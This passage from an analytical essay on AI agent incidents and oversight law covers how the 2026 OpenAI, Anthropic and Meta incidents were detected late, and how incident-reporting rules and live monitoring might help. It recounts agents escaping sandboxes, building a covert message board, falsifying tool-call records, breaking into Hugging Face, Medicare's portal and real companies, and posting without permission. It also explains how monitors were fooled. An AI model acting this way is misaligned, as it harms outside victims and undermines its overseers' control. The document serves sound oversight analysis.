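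Pauses are less attractive if they happen so often that staff start working around the monitor. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor for long-running models deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to reduce needless interruptions. C could also be larger than L if the agent keeps a hospital's computers running.

The rule requires a pause when staff are unsure, so it gives no protection if they wrongly decide that a real alert is false, as Anthropic's reviewers did with some training environments. Requiring a second person to approve each dismissal of a severe alert would help, and with about 31 such alerts a day, the extra work would be manageable.

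All of these are goals and expectations. To judge performance, outsiders would need the actual times, as with the IAEA's timeliness goals, and the number of alerts that staff dismissed and later had to reopen.

OpenAI is still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. It is also working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation automatically if paged staff don't respond within a short period. The manufacturer could use the same arrangement for its unstaffed finance desk. If the agent stopped 15 minutes after an unanswered alert, the expected overnight loss from waiting would fall from $15,600 to $300, and the suppliers would get their money in the morning.

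## Where time was lost in the agent incidents of 2026

The best-documented agent incidents of 2026 left plenty of records, but the companies running the agents often took weeks or months to read or understand them. The table gives four dates for each case. A company "recognises" an incident when it understands that its agent got into someone else's systems or, in Meta's case, helped expose data.

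| Case | Setting | First recorded sign | Company recognises it | Affected party hears | Authority or public hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Internal test | About 26 May; break-in from 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | Internal tests | April for the earliest | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | Internal test | January | August | Date not published | After 31 August |
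| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal | Internal run | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 15 September (intelligence agency), 24 September (public) |
| Meta's internal agent | Everyday use by staff | Day of the exposure | Within about two hours | No notice reported | About a week later, in the press |

Only Meta's agent was in everyday use. OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing theirs without some of the safeguards in their products, so their cases are poor evidence of how often customers' agents break into systems. They are more useful for studying delay, because both companies had full access to the records and good reason to read them.

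### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case began with agents that lacked something they needed for their tasks. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments that often had no internet access, and let them fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note on this server asking other agents for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. OpenAI had given them a shared login, so they didn't have to break in to post notes.

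By 26 May agents had also found a way through the server to the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed disallowed internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related incident in July were still unaware of the message board and its significance.

A security tool raised an alert on 27 June after agents scanned OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the Artifactory server to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the previous evening, but responders seem to have discovered this only eight days later.

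The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. Rebuilding the server also cleared the message board. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw on 6 July and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

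Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed the next few days from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the new board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They went to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

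At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent obtained confidential settings from a Hugging Face server. By the afternoon, about 700 agents had joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. The attack then died down, apparently without OpenAI intervening. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The last actions against Hugging Face that OpenAI describes took place on 13 July.

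Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine underneath the server.

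OpenAI had still not connected its alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI learned from this reply that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

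### Six weeks of warning

The break-in came 46 days after OpenAI's staff first observed the problem, 14 days after the first alert, and more than five days after the company began investigating the outage. Each time, people inside the company already had the information, so a faster feed would have made almost no difference. The company needed a rule for what to do when agents escaped a restriction, and someone with the authority to apply it. Stopping only the run behind the 27 June alert might not have been enough, since agents later got around the July repairs within two days. Keeping all the cyber tests paused until OpenAI understood the message board would probably have prevented the break-in.

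The days from 8 to 13 July are different because OpenAI's account lists no alert between the outage and 19 July. The transcripts existed, but nothing alerted staff to them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and that spotting unwanted behaviour in real time, or close to it, is critical to preventing another such breach. The monitoring was clearly inadequate, but this case did not require detection that fast, because more than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first leak from Hugging Face. A monitor that read each day's transcripts overnight could have raised the alarm in time.

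Speed would have mattered more once the agents were inside, because they spread across Hugging Face's clusters in only 13 hours. It also mattered on 19 July, when staff received the alert while agents were still extending their access.

An outside body that received evidence from both companies might have matched the server's name on 16 July, four days before the companies did. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but three days before agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. It's harder to guess whether an outsider who heard about the 27 June alert would have insisted on stopping the run. The on-call staff knew about the message board and still let the run continue, and an overseer who knew less about the system might have deferred to them.

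### Would OpenAI's current monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have detected the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the new message board appeared about 60 hours before the first leak, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Although agents falsified some of their tool-call records, Wijk and colleagues found that they showed little interest in altering their chains of thought.

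But the company whose monitoring failed made this claim in retrospect. For its investigation, OpenAI made its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation". If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, the incident is no longer a fair test of it. A better test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen.

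OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the page would have stood out among false alarms from tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and confirming its contents was outside their remit.

Even a correct page doesn't stop an agent, as the 27 June alert showed. A day's warning would have been ample if staff had followed OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing, even with the five and a half hours that OpenAI needed on 19 July. The claim that a page would have gone out is therefore more credible than the implied claim that it would have prevented the break-in.

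### Anthropic's unread transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. The review therefore took a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic notified its evaluation partner, Irregular, and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July.

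In each case, the model's prompt described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company with the same name as the fictional target. They obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's production data. In another, Mythos 5 published the malicious software package that 15 real systems then ran. The two organisations Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed anything, so waiting for victims to complain would not have worked.

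The first review also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, in a set of runs with internet access that its AI-assisted search had overlooked. Preparing the files for an outside reader therefore exposed the gap before METR had read any of them.

Anthropic says real-time log monitoring would have helped it find the problem sooner. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a monitor that waited for a run to end would have been too late to prevent much. An hourly check could have interrupted most of them. The malicious package was online for only about an hour, but Mythos 5 had first tried to buy a phone number and then looked for an email provider. Those steps gave a monitor several chances to detect a problem before any outsider could install the package.

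A rule that flagged any connection to an outside address would have been faster and less dependent on judgement. These environments were supposed to be offline, so such a connection was a sign of trouble whatever the model's reasoning. The same rule would raise many more false alarms elsewhere. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, including many that did not come from cyber tests, a first scan for signs of internet access marked 9.2 million for closer reading. That reading found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

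In retrospective tests, Anthropic's new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Its new offline chain-of-thought monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had written so often that its environment was simulated that the monitor treated the claim as true and found no real harm. Sending the transcript to that monitor sooner would not have corrected the error. Anthropic's results are more informative than OpenAI's single favourable claim because they include this failure, but neither company tested its monitors on an unfamiliar incident.

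The fastest response came from outside Anthropic. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published the package, removed it automatically after about an hour. PyPI did not need Anthropic's logs because it had access to the harmful code itself.

An outside recipient might also have noticed a pattern across companies. An OpenAI model reached the internet through a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing environment and used credentials it found to operate a real website. Irregular has told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers in the same environment. A body that received even brief incident reports from all of Irregular's clients could have warned the other clients after the first incident. But that would have required someone to recognise the first incident, and Anthropic didn't recognise any of its own until July.

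### Eighty-eight days on the Medicare portal

OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government website on 19 June, local time. It had instructions to research medical spending and was using a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the restriction. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the information accessed consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

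Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released. These messages make it possible to divide the 88 days between the break-in and the portal's closure into stages.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI had documented it | Up to 54 days |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
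| Until someone at the agency read the email | Almost 36 hours |
| Until the agency took the portal offline | Just over 4 days |

OpenAI found the break-in during a review, begun after the Hugging Face incident, of billions of training and evaluation runs. The first 54 days were lost because OpenAI had not read records it already held, and the next 29 because it did not pass on a finding it had already documented. Faster telemetry would not have shortened the second delay, which is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew whose server its model had entered.

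Services Australia also lost time. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and didn't see the message until the following afternoon. The agency then spent the weekend and two working days confirming the flaw. It informed the Australian Signals Directorate, a national intelligence agency, on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. A direct line to Services Australia's 24-hour security centre might have saved a day or two, which would have been useful but small compared with the 83 days before the email.

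Stopping the break-in would have required a much faster response, within the hour, because the agent worked between about four and five in the morning. A monitor could reasonably have acted when a request was refused and the agent then got around the refusal. Once the agent had finished, the remaining danger was that somebody else would find the same flaw. A prompt warning would have let the agency close the portal in June instead of September.

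Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. The government had spent two weeks on its own response before he announced the incident on 24 September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). During those two weeks, the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. An affected party may therefore want to be told early but delay the public announcement. A duty to notify an authority promptly could serve both purposes if the authority were allowed to keep the report confidential while the affected party fixed the vulnerability.

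### Two hours at Meta

Meta's case is the only one in which an agent in ordinary use helped cause the harm, and it took the least time to resolve. Mann first reported it in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. An engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the agent posted its own answer there without permission. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees without authorisation could see sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

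Sending the agent's log to an overseer faster would probably not have helped. The log would have contained a forum post with plausible technical advice, and the overseer would have had to know that the advice was wrong. Futurism's *Panic Stations* relays Meta's point that the agent made no technical changes itself. A person made the change that exposed the data, so the clearest warning would have been in the records of who could open which files, not in the agent's log.

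Requiring the engineer's approval before the agent could post would have been a better safeguard, provided the engineer had checked the answer. That still might not have prevented the exposure. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that Meta's internal review found additional, unspecified causes. An outside overseer would have had little chance to intervene within two hours. It could have checked afterwards whether anyone had opened the exposed data, since the public has only Meta's statement that no one misused it.

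### Incidents that never become case reports

These cases can't show how well fast monitoring works, because there is usually no incident to report when a monitor stops an agent in its first minute. Slow detection is therefore overrepresented among known incidents. To estimate the effect of faster monitoring, researchers would need companies to also report near misses, the number of runs monitored, and how long each response took.

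Most of the evidence about the companies' delays also comes from their own accounts. OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call staff's advice on 27 June or say how widely the May observation was shared inside the company. Wijk and colleagues could not fill these gaps because their investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response. The staff may have been overloaded, lacked the authority to stop a test, or misjudged the danger, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

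Early explanations can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. An overseer who receives a report within days should expect its dates to be more reliable than its explanation, although in this case the earliest date also changed.

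Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were OpenAI's, and the company confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

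If the employees' account is right, this incident is the clearest case for sending records to an outside recipient, because OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem and the public still didn't hear about it. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's logs, so they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which happened to survive on someone else's server.

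## What laws and voluntary commitments require

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about a break-in it had already documented. A law can shorten such a delay, but laws about records can require a company to do four different things: create records, keep them, hand them over when an authority asks, or notify someone of an incident.

Notification gets the most attention, but it delivers only a summary that the company writes after deciding that something reportable has happened. If the manufacturer had to notify a regulator of its misdirected payment, it could report that an agent had paid a fraudulent invoice and leave out that a finance officer had approved the payment on a screen that didn't show the account number. The regulator would learn this only by obtaining the record.

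### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

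The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* points out that, for most systems, the Act does not specify which fields the log must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

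The payment agent probably falls outside these rules, because paying suppliers is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, however much money the agent moves. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk", but its examples are agents that score credit applications, filter CVs, price insurance or triage emergency calls.

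For high-risk systems, Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Logs kept for six months would still exist if a supplier chased an unpaid invoice after six weeks, but not if a hiring agent's bias emerged only after years. Data protection law can override the minimum.

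Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. If a software firm builds a hiring agent on another company's model, the software firm is the provider and an employer that uses the agent is the deployer, while the model's developer has separate duties. If the chain of thought exists only on the developer's servers, neither article seems to oblige anyone to keep it.

Article 21 requires a provider to give a national authority access to the logs the provider controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. The authority therefore gets the logs themselves, but it must first suspect a problem.

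The EU has postponed the logging and retention duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, a company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Two technical standards were also still drafts in April 2026, according to Help Net Security: prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. Until they are final, companies have to work out for themselves what an adequate log contains.

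Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. An ordinary log can still be useful as evidence, because an investigator can check it against a bank's records. A Help Net Security writer, who is building a product that signs agents' logs, goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have changed it unnoticed. But a standard that required companies to send digests of their logs to an outsider would solve much of the problem cheaply.

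### Incident deadlines

The reporting rules differ in what counts as an incident and in when the deadline starts to run. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* gives the EU AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice specifies the number of days.

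The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives companies 15 days to report a safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, is a useful comparison, though it is not an AI law.

| Rule | What triggers a report | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
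|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office |
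| EU code of practice | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
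| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
| NIS2 | A significant incident at an organisation in a critical sector, including one that could cause severe disruption | The organisation becomes aware of the incident | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a fuller notification; a final report a month later | National cybersecurity response team or authority |

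None of these rules requires a company to send its agents' records to an authority continuously. The closest is California's requirement that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. China's rule requiring a live data feed from electric cars shows that a government can demand much more, but it doesn't cover AI agents.

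The reports can be brief. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use. New York asks for the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. By comparison, Wijk and colleagues needed about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

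California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But the Office of Emergency Services would need the underlying records to find out whether a statement was false.

Article 73 does more to protect evidence. A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A rule like this might have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's repairs to a server erased the agents' first message board. But Article 73 covers changes to the AI system, so it's unclear whether it would protect a message board on a separate server.

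The first report under Article 73 may be incomplete, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving it. If a company reports an incident 15 days after becoming aware of it, official action could come on day 22. That may be soon enough to deal with a faulty product still on sale, but not to reverse a payment.

Deployers must normally tell the provider about a serious incident, and the provider files the report. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under draft guidance, the provider's duties pass to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider, for example because it gets no reply within 24 hours.

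The draft would also reduce duplicate reporting. Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights in sectors that already have equivalent rules, such as critical infrastructure under NIS2, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. NIS2 is better designed for speed because it requires a warning on the first day and allows the explanation to follow later.

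### The deadlines applied to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI staff had at least four occasions to conclude that something reportable had happened: the first sighting around 26 May, the alert of 27 June, the server investigation of 5 July, and 20 July, when the company recognised its role. The break-in began on 11 July, after the first three of these. The next table shows when a report would have been due, depending on which date the deadline is counted from and how long the company had to report.

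| Clock starts | 72 hours | 5 days | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 29 May | 31 May | 2 June | 10 June |
| 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 4 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 12 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 27 July | 4 August |

When the clock starts matters more than how long the deadline is. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours makes the report due 12 days earlier, while starting the clock on 27 June instead of 20 July makes it due 23 days earlier. With a 20 July start, even a 72-hour deadline would have fallen after OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July.

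Lawyers could argue about which date is right, since a company may not count as knowing what only some of its staff have seen. New York's reporting period starts only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer can delay its deadline by putting off that decision.

The deadline in every row also starts running only after somebody has noticed something. Anthropic disclosed its April break-in six days after finding it, well within a 15-day limit, but about three months after it happened. A company that rarely reads its records will have little to report and can still meet every deadline. Notification rules therefore need to be paired with a duty to monitor, because otherwise they disadvantage the companies that monitor most closely.

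### What falls outside the rules

The Hugging Face break-in might not have been reportable. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's duties for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model that it had never released.

California's law covers internal models, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. No one is known to have been hurt in the break-in, so the only trigger that might apply is deception of the developer.

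The agents evaded automated security checks. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking a test designed to bring out hacking, or that their behaviour didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Neither argument is clearly right, since attacking a real company was not part of the test.

The California law applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It does not require reports from companies that only deploy such a model, as the manufacturer does.

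The reports described so far go to authorities, who may have no connection with the victim. Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare break-in to California within 15 days of documenting it, the law would not have required anyone to tell Services Australia. In that case, a duty to warn the owner of the affected system would have been more useful than a duty to send the report to another authority.

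### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these requires companies to keep agents' records or deliver them to an authority, although an auditor would almost certainly need some records. A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

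Some companies have separately promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems.

### Bills in Congress

The US Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Several proposals would fill some of the gaps.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The 72 hours would start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it could not gain time by delaying its conclusion. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt.

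*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum analysis by a non-lawyer, concludes that any model that broke out of its test environment would trigger a report. This is plausible, but the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that it still controlled an agent it was able to shut down. If Congress wants every escape reported, it would be safer to define loss of control to include them.

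The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Republican Nathaniel Moran, has a longer deadline of seven days but covers a much wider range of events. These include behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access. They also include serious incidents that only luck prevented, and reports of these would give researchers some of the evidence that published incidents lack. OpenAI would probably have had to report by 2 June what its staff saw on 26 May.

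A trigger this wide could produce many reports. At the rate of severe flags in OpenAI's test of Astra, a million coding tasks would produce about 630 such flags. Many would not need reporting, but somebody would have to decide which ones did, so the Commerce Department would need to set a sensible threshold.

Moran's bill would bar courts and regulators from using a report against the company that filed it, though they could still establish liability from information they obtained independently. Like the rules on cockpit recordings, this gives up some evidence to encourage fuller accounts, which is reasonable if investigators can get the logs another way. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary demand records, but only to check compliance with the reporting law.

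Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that, according to CNA, would require independent evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator that took three months to complete the assessment would still meet this deadline. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report loss of control over autonomous agents and give auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents.

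Of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act would give outsiders the most direct access to records. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation independent of the AI industry. On request, the developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The duty would cover internal use, and the verifier would report to the government at least every six months.

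Six months is far too long to wait if an agent needs to be stopped. However, the bill entitles verifiers to whatever is reasonably necessary for "ongoing monitoring" as well as for their assessments. A verifier could argue that this includes a daily file of alerts, or even a live feed, though a developer would probably resist.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it.

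## Should an independent overseer receive the records in near real time?

The argument for sending agents' records to an outsider within seconds or minutes has four premises:

1. Deployers sometimes miss, delay or withhold what their records show.
2. Less harm would follow if an outsider saw the records sooner.
3. The outsider could understand the records and act on them.
4. The gain would exceed the cost to privacy, security and business.

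If all four hold for some kind of agent, its records should go to an independent overseer in near real time. They hold much better for some agents than for others, and evidence for making the overseer independent often doesn't support sending it records quickly.

### Missed, delayed and withheld

The incidents of 2026 show that companies overlook evidence and delay passing it on. Anthropic left transcripts of real break-ins unread for months, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to pass on a finding it had already documented. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and OpenAI may contest them.

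Withholding is a more serious charge, and the best-documented case involves a self-driving taxi. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, braked to a stop, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour.

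Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the department's suspension order of 24 October 2023, the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct concluded that staff had meant to play the full video instead of describing the events themselves. A poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video in some of the meetings with officials, and nobody from Cruise described the missing part aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging.

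Cruise's early written reports to the federal road-safety regulator also left out the dragging, which is harder to excuse. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million. In November it admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine.

The car had recorded everything, so a live feed to the department would have exposed the second movement on the first night. A much simpler rule would have done the same by automatically sending the regulator the complete recording of any collision, from a minute before the impact to ten minutes after it. The main weakness was that Cruise chose which part of the recording officials saw.

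Getting the video sooner would still have had some value, because the rest of Cruise's fleet ran the same software. The department suspended Cruise's permits 11 days after it received the full video. If it had received the video on 3 October and taken just as long to act, it would have suspended the permits on 14 October, ten days earlier.

Cruise is only one company in another industry, and officials caught it within days, but nobody knows how rare successful concealment is, because it leaves no case to count. A company can also give outsiders too reassuring a picture without hiding anything from its reviewers. METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's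 research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This dispute is about the pace of research rather than an agent's conduct, so it is only indirect evidence about agents' records.

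### Whether earlier sight would change the outcome

An overseer may see a warning and still do nothing. OpenAI's on-call staff saw one on 27 June and didn't act, and an outsider might have deferred to them. An outsider is more likely to help when nobody inside the company has looked at the records, or when two companies each hold half the evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did for four days in July.

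Outsiders find things that insiders miss. A METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents, and METR and Redwood staff spent three weeks in October on OpenAI's. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. These discoveries are valuable because a flaw in a monitor can hide many bad actions, but they came from visits rather than a live feed.

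A second reader of the records adds more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the manufacturer's payment agent suffers one fraud a year, which loses $1,200 an hour. The finance desk misses one in ten of these frauds, and a missed fraud runs for 30 days and costs $864,000. Suppose also that an overseer catches half of the frauds the desk misses.

If the overseer reads a daily file and stops the fraud after a day, the loss falls to $28,800. The expected saving is

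> 0.1 × 0.5 × ($864,000 − $28,800) = $41,760 a year

A live stream that let the overseer stop the fraud after an hour would save only $1,380 more a year, so nearly all the benefit comes from having a second reader rather than from that reader's speed. If the overseer used the same kind of monitor as the manufacturer and caught only one in 20 of the missed frauds, the saving from the daily file would fall to $4,176. For example, an overseer with a monitor like Anthropic's offline one might also have believed Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

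If the agent could instead lose the whole $864,000 in ten minutes, a daily file would not prevent any of the loss, and neither would a stream if a person needed two hours to respond. Near-real-time reporting to an outsider is therefore most useful for harm that unfolds over several hours, like the agents' spread through Hugging Face's systems.

### What regulators do with live data elsewhere

The clearest precedent for a live feed to an outside authority is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Emergency Response Data System, which connects the computers of nuclear power plants to the commission's operations centre. The link is normally off, but federal rules require a plant to switch it on within an hour of declaring an "alert", the second-lowest of four emergency classes, or anything more serious. The plant then sends a fixed set of measurements, such as coolant pressure, reactor power,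 radiation levels and wind direction, every 15 to 60 seconds.

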